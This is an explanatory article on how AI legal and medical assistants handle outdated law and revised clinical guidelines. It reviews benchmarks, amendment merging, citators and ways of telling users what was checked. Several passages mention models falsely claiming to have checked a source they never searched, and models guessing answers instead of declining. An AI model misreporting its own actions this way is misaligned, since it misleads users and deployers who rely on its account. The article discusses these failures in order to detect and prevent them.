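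A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively made a large difference on old-law cases. GPT-5.4 at high effort rose from 0.24 to 0.42, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from less than 0.15 to almost 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort reached only 0.11. Deployers can easily add such a reminder to their instructions, but the assistant still needs the text of the old law and a way to select it.

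These results don't measure how often models err in everyday use. Huang and colleagues deliberately had old law apply in half of their cases, and the share in a law firm's work could be much smaller. The Civil Code also replaced several statutes at once, so the preference may be weaker for a small amendment.

### Results from newer models

Two other studies from 2026 tested different models and found similar results. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 60.6% correct. It was right 92.9% of the time when it was shown a version and only had to say whether that version was in force on the date. Models are better at checking a version than at recalling one, which is another reason for the service to supply the candidate versions.

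In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on French tax law. They built a collection of 32,436 dated versions of tax provisions. One article, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions. They asked the models 209 questions about the allowances, thresholds and other figures that applied on a given date, and counted an answer as correct only if it cited the right article and gave the exact figure.

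| What the models had | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 3.0% |
| The right article, in its current version | 2.7% |
| Search over dated versions | 98.3% |

The first two figures are low partly because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that the models had failed to answer from memory in four attempts, and dropped almost every question whose answer still appeared in the current text. The figures therefore do not estimate how often a legal assistant is wrong.

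The 98.3% is more informative, because the search had to find both the article and the version. The smaller and weaker models did almost as well as the strongest ones, and none scored below 95%. But 84% of the questions included the article number, and the answer was a figure the model could copy from the text. The German questions, which required applying the law to a set of facts, better show what remains difficult once the assistant has the right version.

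### What a date filter cannot decide

Someone or something has to choose the filter's as-of date. A dispute can involve many dates, and which one counts is a legal question. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 2023 court ruling on a guarantee given in 2016. A filter that uses the ruling date would select the Civil Code, although the earlier law may govern the guarantee.

A version can also be in force on the right date and still not apply to the case. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), which describes functions for legal search software, therefore has one for versions that were valid on a date and another for versions that apply. Both also accept an "observer" date, so the software can show the law as people saw it on that date. This matters when a legislature backdates a change. Suppose a law passed in June takes effect from the previous January. Someone asking today about an event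 in March needs the backdated rule, but a court judging a lawyer's advice from March, as in *Smith v. Lewis*, would want the law the lawyer could have found at the time.

The rule on which cases a change covers is often in the amending act and missing from the consolidated statute. Florida's 2023 act contains such a rule for the two-year limit. An assistant should therefore look up a past rule in this order:

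1. Ask where the events took place, what happened and when.
2. Identify the event that decides which law applies, such as the injury, the contract or the audit opinion.
3. Fetch the version in force on that date, together with the next version if there is one.
4. Read the amending act for a sentence that extends the new rule to earlier events or limits it to later ones.
5. Apply the version that this produces, and name both the version and the date in the answer.

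Fan and colleagues trained a small model to do part of this itself. Each section in their collection is labelled with the dates it was in force, and they rewarded the model for correctly answering questions set in different years. It learned to include dates in its searches and outperformed all the systems they compared it with on questions that depended on the year. A deployer using a commercial model cannot easily retrain it, but can use ordinary software to select sections by date.

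### When nobody has published the old version

A date filter works only if someone has compiled the text for each period. Legislatures usually publish amendments as instructions, such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000", which someone must then consolidate, or merge into the statute. In Germany, the government's website gives only the current text, and its updates are sometimes late. Prior and colleagues found that a data protection act in effect since 14 May 2024 was still missing from the consolidated text on 30 July 2025.

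Researchers tested whether GPT-4.1-mini could merge amendments into existing law. The model received a section and an amendment and had to produce the new text. Of 908 attempts, 50.3% matched the official version exactly. The rate was 76% for the Criminal Code but 30% for the Income Tax Act, partly because the software that extracted amendments from PDF files introduced errors.

The model did worse when it had to apply several amendments in a row, because a mistake in one can remove the words that the next one changes. Only 20.5% of 117 such chains, averaging 2.8 amendments each, ended in an exact match. If the model applied each amendment correctly half the time, independently of the others, about 15% of chains would match, so the poor result is roughly what single-step errors would produce.

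Software that compares wording would miss most of the problem, because a single word can change a legal duty, as when "must" becomes "may". The merged texts were 93% to 99% similar to the official ones by standard measures, but a legal expert who reviewed 100 of the imperfect texts found that 36 materially changed the section's content and another 12 affected important rights. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of all merged sections misstate the law in a way that matters.

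GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. The format of the source also matters a great deal. Prior and colleagues describe an older Japanese system that reached 99.5% accuracy in 2008 by applying sixteen hand-written patterns to well-structured files. A Greek system that used inconsistent PDFs initially reached 37%.

Software can also make mistakes when it only lists which provisions changed which others. Shah and colleagues used an AI assistant to extract 186 such links from 111 Indian documents on rooftop solar power. Two of them checked 34 of the links and judged that five were not changes. A deployer should use an official or professionally edited version history wherever one exists, and have a lawyer compare any machine-merged section with the amendment before the assistant relies on it.

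### Overruled cases

In countries such as the United States and Britain, much of the law comes from court decisions, which later courts can overrule. An overruled opinion stays online unchanged, so an assistant can quote it accurately and still be wrong about the law. American courts ordinarily apply an overruling to cases that are still open, even if the events came earlier, so an assistant usually needs to know whether a precedent is valid today rather than whether it was valid at the time of the events.

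*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models can recognise an overruling. It used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The models received the full later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long, and answered three questions: which case it overruled, whether it overruled a named case (always true), and whether the earlier case had overruled the later one (always false). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

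| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

The scores on the reversed claim are weak evidence of legal understanding, because a model can reject the claim just by comparing two years, and one that always answered "false" would score 100%. The errors on the other questions are more useful. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier cases, and one model named only one of them. GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 of the 236 overrulings, which is more dangerous than answering "unknown", as Gemini 2.5 Pro did 131 times.

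The models also did worse on older opinions. GPT-5 named the right case for 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, although the earliest group has just 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that archaic language and citation styles caused the drop. All of these models are more than a year old, so current ones may read long opinions better. But even with a better model, an assistant that has found only the earlier case needs another source to discover that a later opinion overruled it.

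### Citators

A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and flags those that overrule, reverse or criticise it. American lawyers mostly use Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. Both are expensive, and the non-profit Free Law Project plans to build a free one with AI, according to WisBlawg's *Is It Still Good Law?* (2025).

Citators make mistakes too. For a 2018 study, the law librarian Paul Hellyer took 73 federal appeal decisions from January 1984 and found 357 later references to them that at least one of three citators had marked as negative. He then read the later opinions himself, as Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* describes. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative references, according to Midpage's *Future Citators*. Midpage has an interest in this result because it sells a competing product.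 The true rate of missed references could be even higher, because the sample excluded any that all three services missed.

However, most negative references are less serious than an overruling. A court may only criticise a case or decline to extend it. A June 2026 comparison by LexisNexis reports that Shepard's and KeyCite identify reversed and overruled cases at nearly identical rates. This is only partly reassuring, because LexisNexis owns Shepard's and both products could miss the same cases.

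Shepard's and KeyCite rely on human editors, while the legal technology company Paxton built a citator that uses only AI. Paxton reported 94% accuracy on 2,400 examples, according to LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). That rate could produce many false alarms, because most of the cases lawyers cite are still valid. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cited cases have been overruled and the citator is right 94% of the time for both valid and overruled cases. It would catch about 19 of the 20, but would also flag about 59 of the 980 valid cases. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be right, so a lawyer would have to read the flagged cases.

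### Tests of AI legal research tools

In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI compared three specialist legal research tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers. The clinical tests lack such a comparison with real professionals. The AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). For the authority of their sources, the legal tools scored 76%, ChatGPT 70% and the lawyers 68%. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes the test as an extension of one Vals published in February 2025.

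These results suggest that an assistant need not be worse than a lawyer who does the research alone. But a buyer can't tell from them how often a tool relies on an overruled case or a superseded statute, because an overall accuracy score combines many kinds of error. The specialist tools did only slightly better than ChatGPT, which suggests that labeling a product as a legal tool is weak evidence that it handles dates well.

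A law firm can test whether AI tools rely on overruled cases by listing precedents that courts have overruled in the past few years, asking each tool a question that each case used to settle, and counting how often the tool still presents the case as current law. The list should include cases that were overruled only in part, since the rest of the opinion may still be valid.

The firm should also include cases that became outdated because a statute changed. A Florida opinion from 2015 may state correctly that an injured person had four years to sue. No court needs to overrule it, and a citator may show no warning if the opinion is mainly about something else. More than half of the Thai court decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked cite law that has since changed, so this problem could be common. An assistant that takes a deadline from a court opinion should look up the statute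 as it stood on the date of the injury, even when the citator shows the case is still good law.

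## Making the answer follow the revised rule

An assistant that has found the current guideline can still give advice that mixes old and new, as a recent change in American blood pressure guidance shows. Doctors used to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with a 2013 calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, and started medication for stage 1 hypertension (130–139/80–89 mmHg) at a risk of 10% or more. In 2025 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced the calculator with one called PREVENT and lowered the threshold to 7.5%.

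Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, describe a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension and a PREVENT risk of 8.4%. Under the old rule, he would receive only lifestyle advice; under the new one, he would also receive medication. An assistant with the new guideline might use PREVENT but compare the result with a 10% threshold and wrongly withhold medication. Or it might recommend medication but omit the lifestyle changes. Neither answer achieves full incorporation, which means including every clinically relevant part of the revised recommendation and dropping what it replaced.

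### How often models carry over the whole revision

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured this with a test called ChronoEvo. They started from the guideline chains that Guan and colleagues had assembled and kept the direct revisions for which they had the full text of both versions. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 changed recommendations, then checked each against the guidelines in a separate step. That left 1,709 revisions from 308 guideline updates.

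ChronoEvo sorts the revisions into 12 kinds. The most common is a new recommendation (541). Others change diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), strength or certainty (149), decision thresholds (116) or monitoring (76). The rest widen (104) or narrow (65) the group of patients covered, remove a recommendation (75), replace one (73) or fit none of these kinds (17).

Zeng and colleagues asked models for the current recommendation under three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, the model received the clinical topic, the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline. The prior-only condition left out the passages, and the closed-book condition gave only the topic. The scores below are from the full-evidence condition, so the models did not have to find or remember anything.

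GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the direction of the change (recognition), whether it was consistent with the current recommendation (clinical correctness), and whether it incorporated the revision fully. The table shows four of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Revisions not fully carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 378 |
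| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 555 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 677 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 709 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models. It missed the change itself in only about 34 cases but failed to carry over the whole revision in about 378, so a deployer that only tests whether its assistant knows about a change would miss most of these errors. About 144 of Sol's answers were clinically wrong, so at least 234 of the incomplete ones were still consistent with the new guideline. Larger models did only slightly better. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters fully incorporated 63.2% of revisions, compared with 58.5% for the four-billion version.

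### Which revisions go wrong

Zeng and colleagues analysed the errors of Qwen3-4B in detail, though stronger models may fail differently. When a guideline had replaced one recommendation with another, the model recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 41.1%. When a guideline had removed a recommendation, the model fully incorporated the change in 72.0% of cases. A likely reason is that a replacement requires the model to drop the old advice and also state the new advice with all its conditions. This contrast is only suggestive, because there were only about 75 revisions of each kind and the differences across all 12 kinds were not statistically significant.

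Old content persisted most often when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7% of answers) or had widened (10.6%) or narrowed (9.2%) the group of patients it covered. With new recommendations, it persisted in 3.0% of answers. These differences remained after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for text length and the years between versions, and procedural changes also carried a higher risk. After these changes to existing recommendations, much of the old advice is still right, which may make the outdated part harder to separate.

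Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate 41.5% of revisions, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9% of answers and combined incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. At least three-quarters of its incomplete answers therefore left out or misstated part of the new rule without keeping any of the old one. Long recommendations were especially difficult, probably because they contain more conditions to get right.

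This may explain why a better instruction made little difference. Zeng and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of conflicting older guidance. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, or about 41 more correct answers. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it doesn't identify the conditions the model has missed.

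### What the scores leave uncertain

Two surgeons, one orthopaedic and one cardiac, independently assessed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's scores, then settled their disagreements. They judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the revision. Of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate it, 61 were clinically wrong. GPT-5 had judged that 57.3% of the same answers fully incorporated the revision, slightly more than the surgeons did. The sample included extra cases of the harder kinds, so these percentages do not apply to the whole test.

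GPT-5 also extracted and verified the revisions, so the same blind spots could affect both the questions and the scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol rescored Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap between recognition and full incorporation was almost the same (31.4 percentage points instead of 32.3). That is reassuring, although both scorers come from OpenAI.

Some of the omissions may come from the design of the test. The models received selected passages from the new guideline, while the scorer compared their answers with a full statement of the recommendation. If those passages lacked a condition, the model could not have included it. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which makes omissions more likely.

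ChronoEvo also does not show how often doctors make the same mistakes. Bergamaschi and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, offer a partial comparison on general clinical cases. Nine primary care physicians, who could use ordinary reference works, wrote plans for 200 written cases, and 50.5% of the plans followed the recommended care. After the physicians saw an AI recommendation and could revise their plans, 70.0% did. More than half the cases required hospital or specialist care, and the scoring penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests. A busy doctor's brief note could lose marks that a model's long list would gain, so a more complete plan may not mean better care.

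### Whether models reject outdated advice

A user may put the old rule into the question, for example by asking whether to continue a treatment the guideline no longer recommends. DriftMedQA (also called ConflictMedQA) tests a similar case. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. A language model turned these into 4,290 patient scenarios, and seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each one.

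GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Its average of 65% was the best of the seven models, and endorsing everything would have scored 50%. Each model also contradicted itself, endorsing both versions of a recommendation in at least a third of the cases where it endorsed either one.

The researchers made the old versions by altering the current text, for instance by changing an age limit or swapping one drug for another, so many may never have been official advice. These models, now well out of date themselves, often accepted plausible but wrong recommendations. The study did not measure how often a model repeats a rule that doctors once followed.

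DriftMedQA tested some models with current recommendations supplied through retrieval. All of them endorsed more of the current advice, but two small ones became worse at rejecting the outdated version. For Llama 3 8B, the rate of self-contradiction rose from 45% to 70%. Deployers should therefore test an assistant with questions that assume the old rule, even if it always receives the new one.

### Conflict between memory and the supplied text

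Models usually follow a single supplied document even when it contradicts their memory, as the experiments with outdated passages showed, but they do so less often once they have given their own answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models 450 factual questions and showed them a sentence that contradicted what they had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when it came with the question, but 85.1% when the model had already answered. GPT-5.5 fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Models were most likely to keep their learned answers about well-known subjects, and an old medical rule that thousands of web pages repeat could be similarly hard to override.

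These questions were mostly about films and books, and the supplied sentences were false, so the rates will differ for guidelines. Even so, an assistant should retrieve the new rule before it drafts an answer, because it is more likely to keep the old advice if it drafts from memory and looks for corrections afterwards.

Telling a model to use only the supplied text does not remove the conflict between that text and the model's memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 that instruction, and its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower on passages with implausible claims that contradicted its memory than on passages that agreed with it. The drop may be smaller for a real guideline, which is more plausible than those passages. Sun and colleagues also found that such conflicts bias models that grade other models' answers, so a model used as a checker could mark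 a correct new rule as an error.

Old text in the input can cause mistakes too. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol long logs of warehouse and software operations and asked for the current state of one item. The model answered 9 of 40 questions correctly from the full history and all 40 from a summary of the current state. A guideline with two versions is far simpler than a log of 2,048 operations. But in a simpler test on a small Qwen model, moving an old value labelled as historical closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no such errors.

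The amount of current text a model receives also affects its answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models on 630 cases where a clinical reference work had changed its advice. On average, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases from memory and about 86% when given the whole revised entry. On the study's general set of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with the relevant section (96.2%) than with the full entry (92.4%). For example, with the full entry it usually postponed an urgent spinal scan because it applied a rule for uncomplicated back pain. But a short excerpt can omit something important, such as the antibiotics for a complication of Crohn's disease, which appeared only in another section.

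### Checking a draft against the revision

These findings suggest keeping the old rule away from the model that drafts the answer and using it in a separate check:

1. When a guideline changes, write a record of the old rule, the new rule, what changed, who the change affects and what stays the same. A clinician should approve it.
2. Turn each item into short yes-or-no questions about a draft answer.
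3. Give the drafting model the patient's details and the new rule, with its conditions, before it writes anything.
4. In a separate request, give a checking model the draft, the record and the questions.
5. Rewrite the parts that fail and check again. If the draft still fails, show the user the guideline's own wording or refer the question to a person.

For the blood pressure revision, the record and questions could look like this:

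| Item | Record | Questions about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Start medication at a risk of 10% or more on the Pooled Cohort Equations | Does it avoid the 10% threshold? Does it avoid the old calculator? |
| New rule | Start medication, alongside lifestyle changes, at a risk of 7.5% or more on PREVENT | Does it recommend medication if the patient meets this threshold? |
| What changed | Both the threshold and the calculator | Does it use 7.5%? Does it use PREVENT? |
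| Who the change affects | Adults with stage 1 hypertension whose treatment depends on this risk score | Does it confirm the blood pressure range? |
| What stays the same | Lifestyle changes are still part of treatment | Does it recommend them? |

Suppose the draft for the 57-year-old man reads: "His PREVENT risk is 8.4%, which is below the treatment threshold of 10%, so advise lifestyle changes and review." It uses the right calculator and keeps the lifestyle advice, but it fails the questions on the threshold and the medication. A corrected answer would be:

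> He has stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 8.4% on the PREVENT calculator. The 2025 American guideline recommends starting blood pressure medication alongside lifestyle changes because his risk is above its 7.5% threshold.

The question about the calculator catches an error that this patient's result would hide. His risk on the old calculator is 8.1%, so a draft that compared that figure with the new 7.5% threshold would still recommend medication. For a patient with a risk of 8.1% on the old calculator and 6% on PREVENT, the same error would wrongly place the patient above the new threshold. A deployer should therefore test each record on several patients, including some for whom the old rule, the new rule and a mixture of the two give different answers.

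### Evidence that such a check helps

No study has tested this whole procedure on revised guidelines, but there is evidence for some of its parts.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a similar method called verify-and-revise. It splits a draft into individual claims, compares each with the guideline and rewrites only those that the guideline contradicts. This can catch an outdated threshold but not a missing condition, because it checks only claims that appear in the draft. To catch omissions, the questions have to be based on the rule.

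*Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) reports that a system built on guideline passages reduced omissions of required knowledge from 16.3% to 5.3%, and conflicts from 16.3% to 2.7%. The baseline model had no retrieved text, so the gain may come mostly from having the guideline. There is only indirect evidence that writing out the contrast between the old and new rules helps. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* used such contrasts to train a small model, whose accuracy on cancer staging rose from 57.6% to as much as 64.8%. Every training format included the contrast, so the result does not show how much the contrast contributed.

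There is better evidence that people should review the records and questions. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), models classified 34.9% of substantive conflicts between sources as merely apparent, so a model that lists what changed may understate it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested a model-written checklist for another kind of report. The checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports, and the model's own reviews did not improve it. After one revision based on 36 correctly labeled reports, it passed more than 80% of correct reports and still caught every error it had caught before. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) recommends wording each item to test one necessary thing that a checker can verify directly from the answer.

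False alarms could make the check impractical. If each of eight questions wrongly failed a good draft 5% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of good drafts would fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Each unnecessary rewrite takes time and could introduce a new error.

A deployer can measure both effects by having the assistant answer questions about the same few hundred revisions with and without the check, and having clinicians score the answers without knowing which ones were checked. They should count the errors the check removed, the correct answers it spoiled, and how many of the remaining omissions would change a patient's care.

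## Telling the user what was checked and how old the answer is

An answer from a model's memory can look exactly like one based on a statute the assistant opened a minute ago. To tell them apart, and to know what to do next, the user needs five pieces of information:

1. **The rule.** The section or recommendation behind the answer, named precisely enough for the user to find it.
2. **Its issuer and date.** Who made the rule, and when this version took effect.
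3. **The currency check.** Whether the assistant confirmed that the rule was in force on the as-of date, where it looked and when.
4. **What it could not check.** A page that would not open, or a fact that the user did not give.
5. **The next step.** What to do, by when, and who can help.

### Three wordings for the same question

Suppose a German tenant receives notice in November 2026 and objects by email, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. The landlord is wrong, because the Civil Code has accepted email since January 2025. The tenant asks an assistant, which could add a general disclaimer to its answer:

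> I'm an AI, not a lawyer, and this isn't legal advice.

It could instead give a bare cutoff date, here the one that the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6 Astra:

> My training data ends in April 2026.

If the assistant has opened the current code, it can be specific:

> Your email counts because, since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has required only "text form" for a tenant's objection, which includes email. I checked the section on the federal justice ministry's website today. I don't know when your tenancy ends. The landlord can refuse to extend it if you object less than two months before that date, so I suggest asking a tenants' association to check the timing and your reasons.

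The disclaimer and the cutoff date could accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. A model trained on text up to April 2026 may still use the older rule instead of the January 2025 one, so the cutoff date may mislead the tenant, who could reasonably assume that the answer reflects the newer rule.

The same three wordings can be compared for the 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension, if he asks whether he needs medication.

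| Wording | What the tenant can do | What the patient can do |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Look for a lawyer, without knowing which point is in doubt | See a doctor, without knowing what to ask |
| Bare cutoff date | Search for changes after April 2026 | Search for guidelines issued after April 2026 |
| Specific statement | Send the landlord the section and check the two-month limit | Ask whether the doctor used the PREVENT calculator and whether the result is 7.5% or more |

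Software should fill in the details of what was checked, and when, from its own logs. A model can write "I checked this today" without having run a search, so the service should allow that sentence only when the log contains a successful request for the official page. The wording should also match the result, since "I found no newer version" is a weaker statement than "the issuer lists this version as in force", and a user may not notice the difference unless the assistant explains it. If the page did not open, the assistant should say so and give the date of the copy it used.

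An assistant should also tell the user whether it has checked its cutoff date, because models often misstate theirs. *Stealth Model Swap?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, while Llamaha, an unofficial list of cutoffs, gives 1 December 2025. The poster suspected that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model, but GPT-5.5 getting its own cutoff wrong would explain the answer equally well.

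### How disclaimers have declined

The best data on what models tell users are about the general disclaimer. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 health questions based on common web searches. In early 2025 they asked each question three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, and did not count suggestions to see a doctor.

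| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline behind these averages was uneven. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall for medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The later figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

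Even the older models often left out disclaimers where outdated advice could be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. The study accessed the models through their APIs, so it did not count the fixed notices that many chat products display.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. This could remind users that no clinician has reviewed the advice, but it would do little to help them spot outdated advice, because "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether the recommended dose is current or was withdrawn last year.

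OpenAI has since moved further away from routine caveats. A March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant aimed to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and to improve answers that use web search, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Replacing a caveat with a search helps the user, provided the model actually runs the search.

### How often models guess

A model that declines questions it can't answer gives the user a useful warning. Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions, which models can answer from memory or decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law.

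The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The table combines the current results page with figures that the firm published in October and November 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

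| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The two results for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that a deployer should test a model at the effort setting its service will use. A low rate does not mean a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

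Conversely, a model with high accuracy can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis calculates the net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure outdated knowledge. A model guesses when it has no reliable memory of the answer, but a model that learned Florida's old four-year deadline has a strong memory of a rule that used to be right. Training it to decline when its memory is weak would not stop it from answering "four years". If the test included such a question, that answer would be counted as wrong in the same way as an invented one. Only a test with a separate category for the old rule, like the one on revised guidelines, can distinguish the two.

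Search does not fully remove the problem either. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that a model with a search tool still needs enough knowledge to choose what to search for. An assistant whose training data did not include PREVENT may search for the old risk calculator by name and find many pages explaining how to use it.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI says that in August 2026 it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. The clarification matters when a user's question assumes an old rule, as when a patient asks how to continue a treatment that the guideline no longer recommends.

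OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. What the model does includes checking whether an answer is current, so a model that reports a search it never ran would violate the Spec. Another value, care, includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on.

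In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty. Its examples of good professional conduct include being honest about what one did and did not do.

Having a model admit when it is uncertain only partly protects users from outdated answers, because the model can state an old rule without any sign of doubt. The deployer therefore has to give it a reason to doubt, such as today's date, the tested effective cutoff for the subject, or a record that the rule has changed.

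An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. By that rule, the assistant should disclose the tenant's two-month limit, because a tenant who misses it could lose the home. Once the assistant has checked the rule on the limit, it usually doesn't need to mention its general training cutoff.

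Under the new Spec, the model should also raise relevant information and overlooked consequences without substituting its own judgement for the user's (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This supports answering the tenant's question and explaining the remaining risk, rather than refusing because the subject is law.

All this guidance describes a goal, as OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company as acknowledging that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A deployer should therefore count how often its assistant names the rule, the date and the check.

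### Laws that require developers to publish data dates

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, developers give the month they last collected training data and the period over which they gathered text from the web. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

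California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The documentation must include the period in which they collected the data, whether collection is continuing, and when they first used the data in development.

These laws help a deployer check a developer's published cutoff, but the date when text was collected does not show how current the rules in it are, because new collections contain old pages. Neither law requires developers to disclose an effective cutoff for medicine or law.

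Few users are likely to see the dates, because both laws require publication on a website rather than beside an answer. A tenant using a housing charity's chatbot would have to find out which model it runs on, then find the developer's document. That document would not show whether the chatbot had looked up section 574b. Only the deployer's logs contain that information, so only the deployer can give it to the tenant.

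### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments suggest that people respond to stated uncertainty and that its wording matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they relied less on its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

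In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three ways of discouraging blind trust in a language model, one of which was a disclaimer. Their 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in images, saw the model's advice, and then answered again. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. A warning that makes people doubt all advice also leads them to reject good advice.

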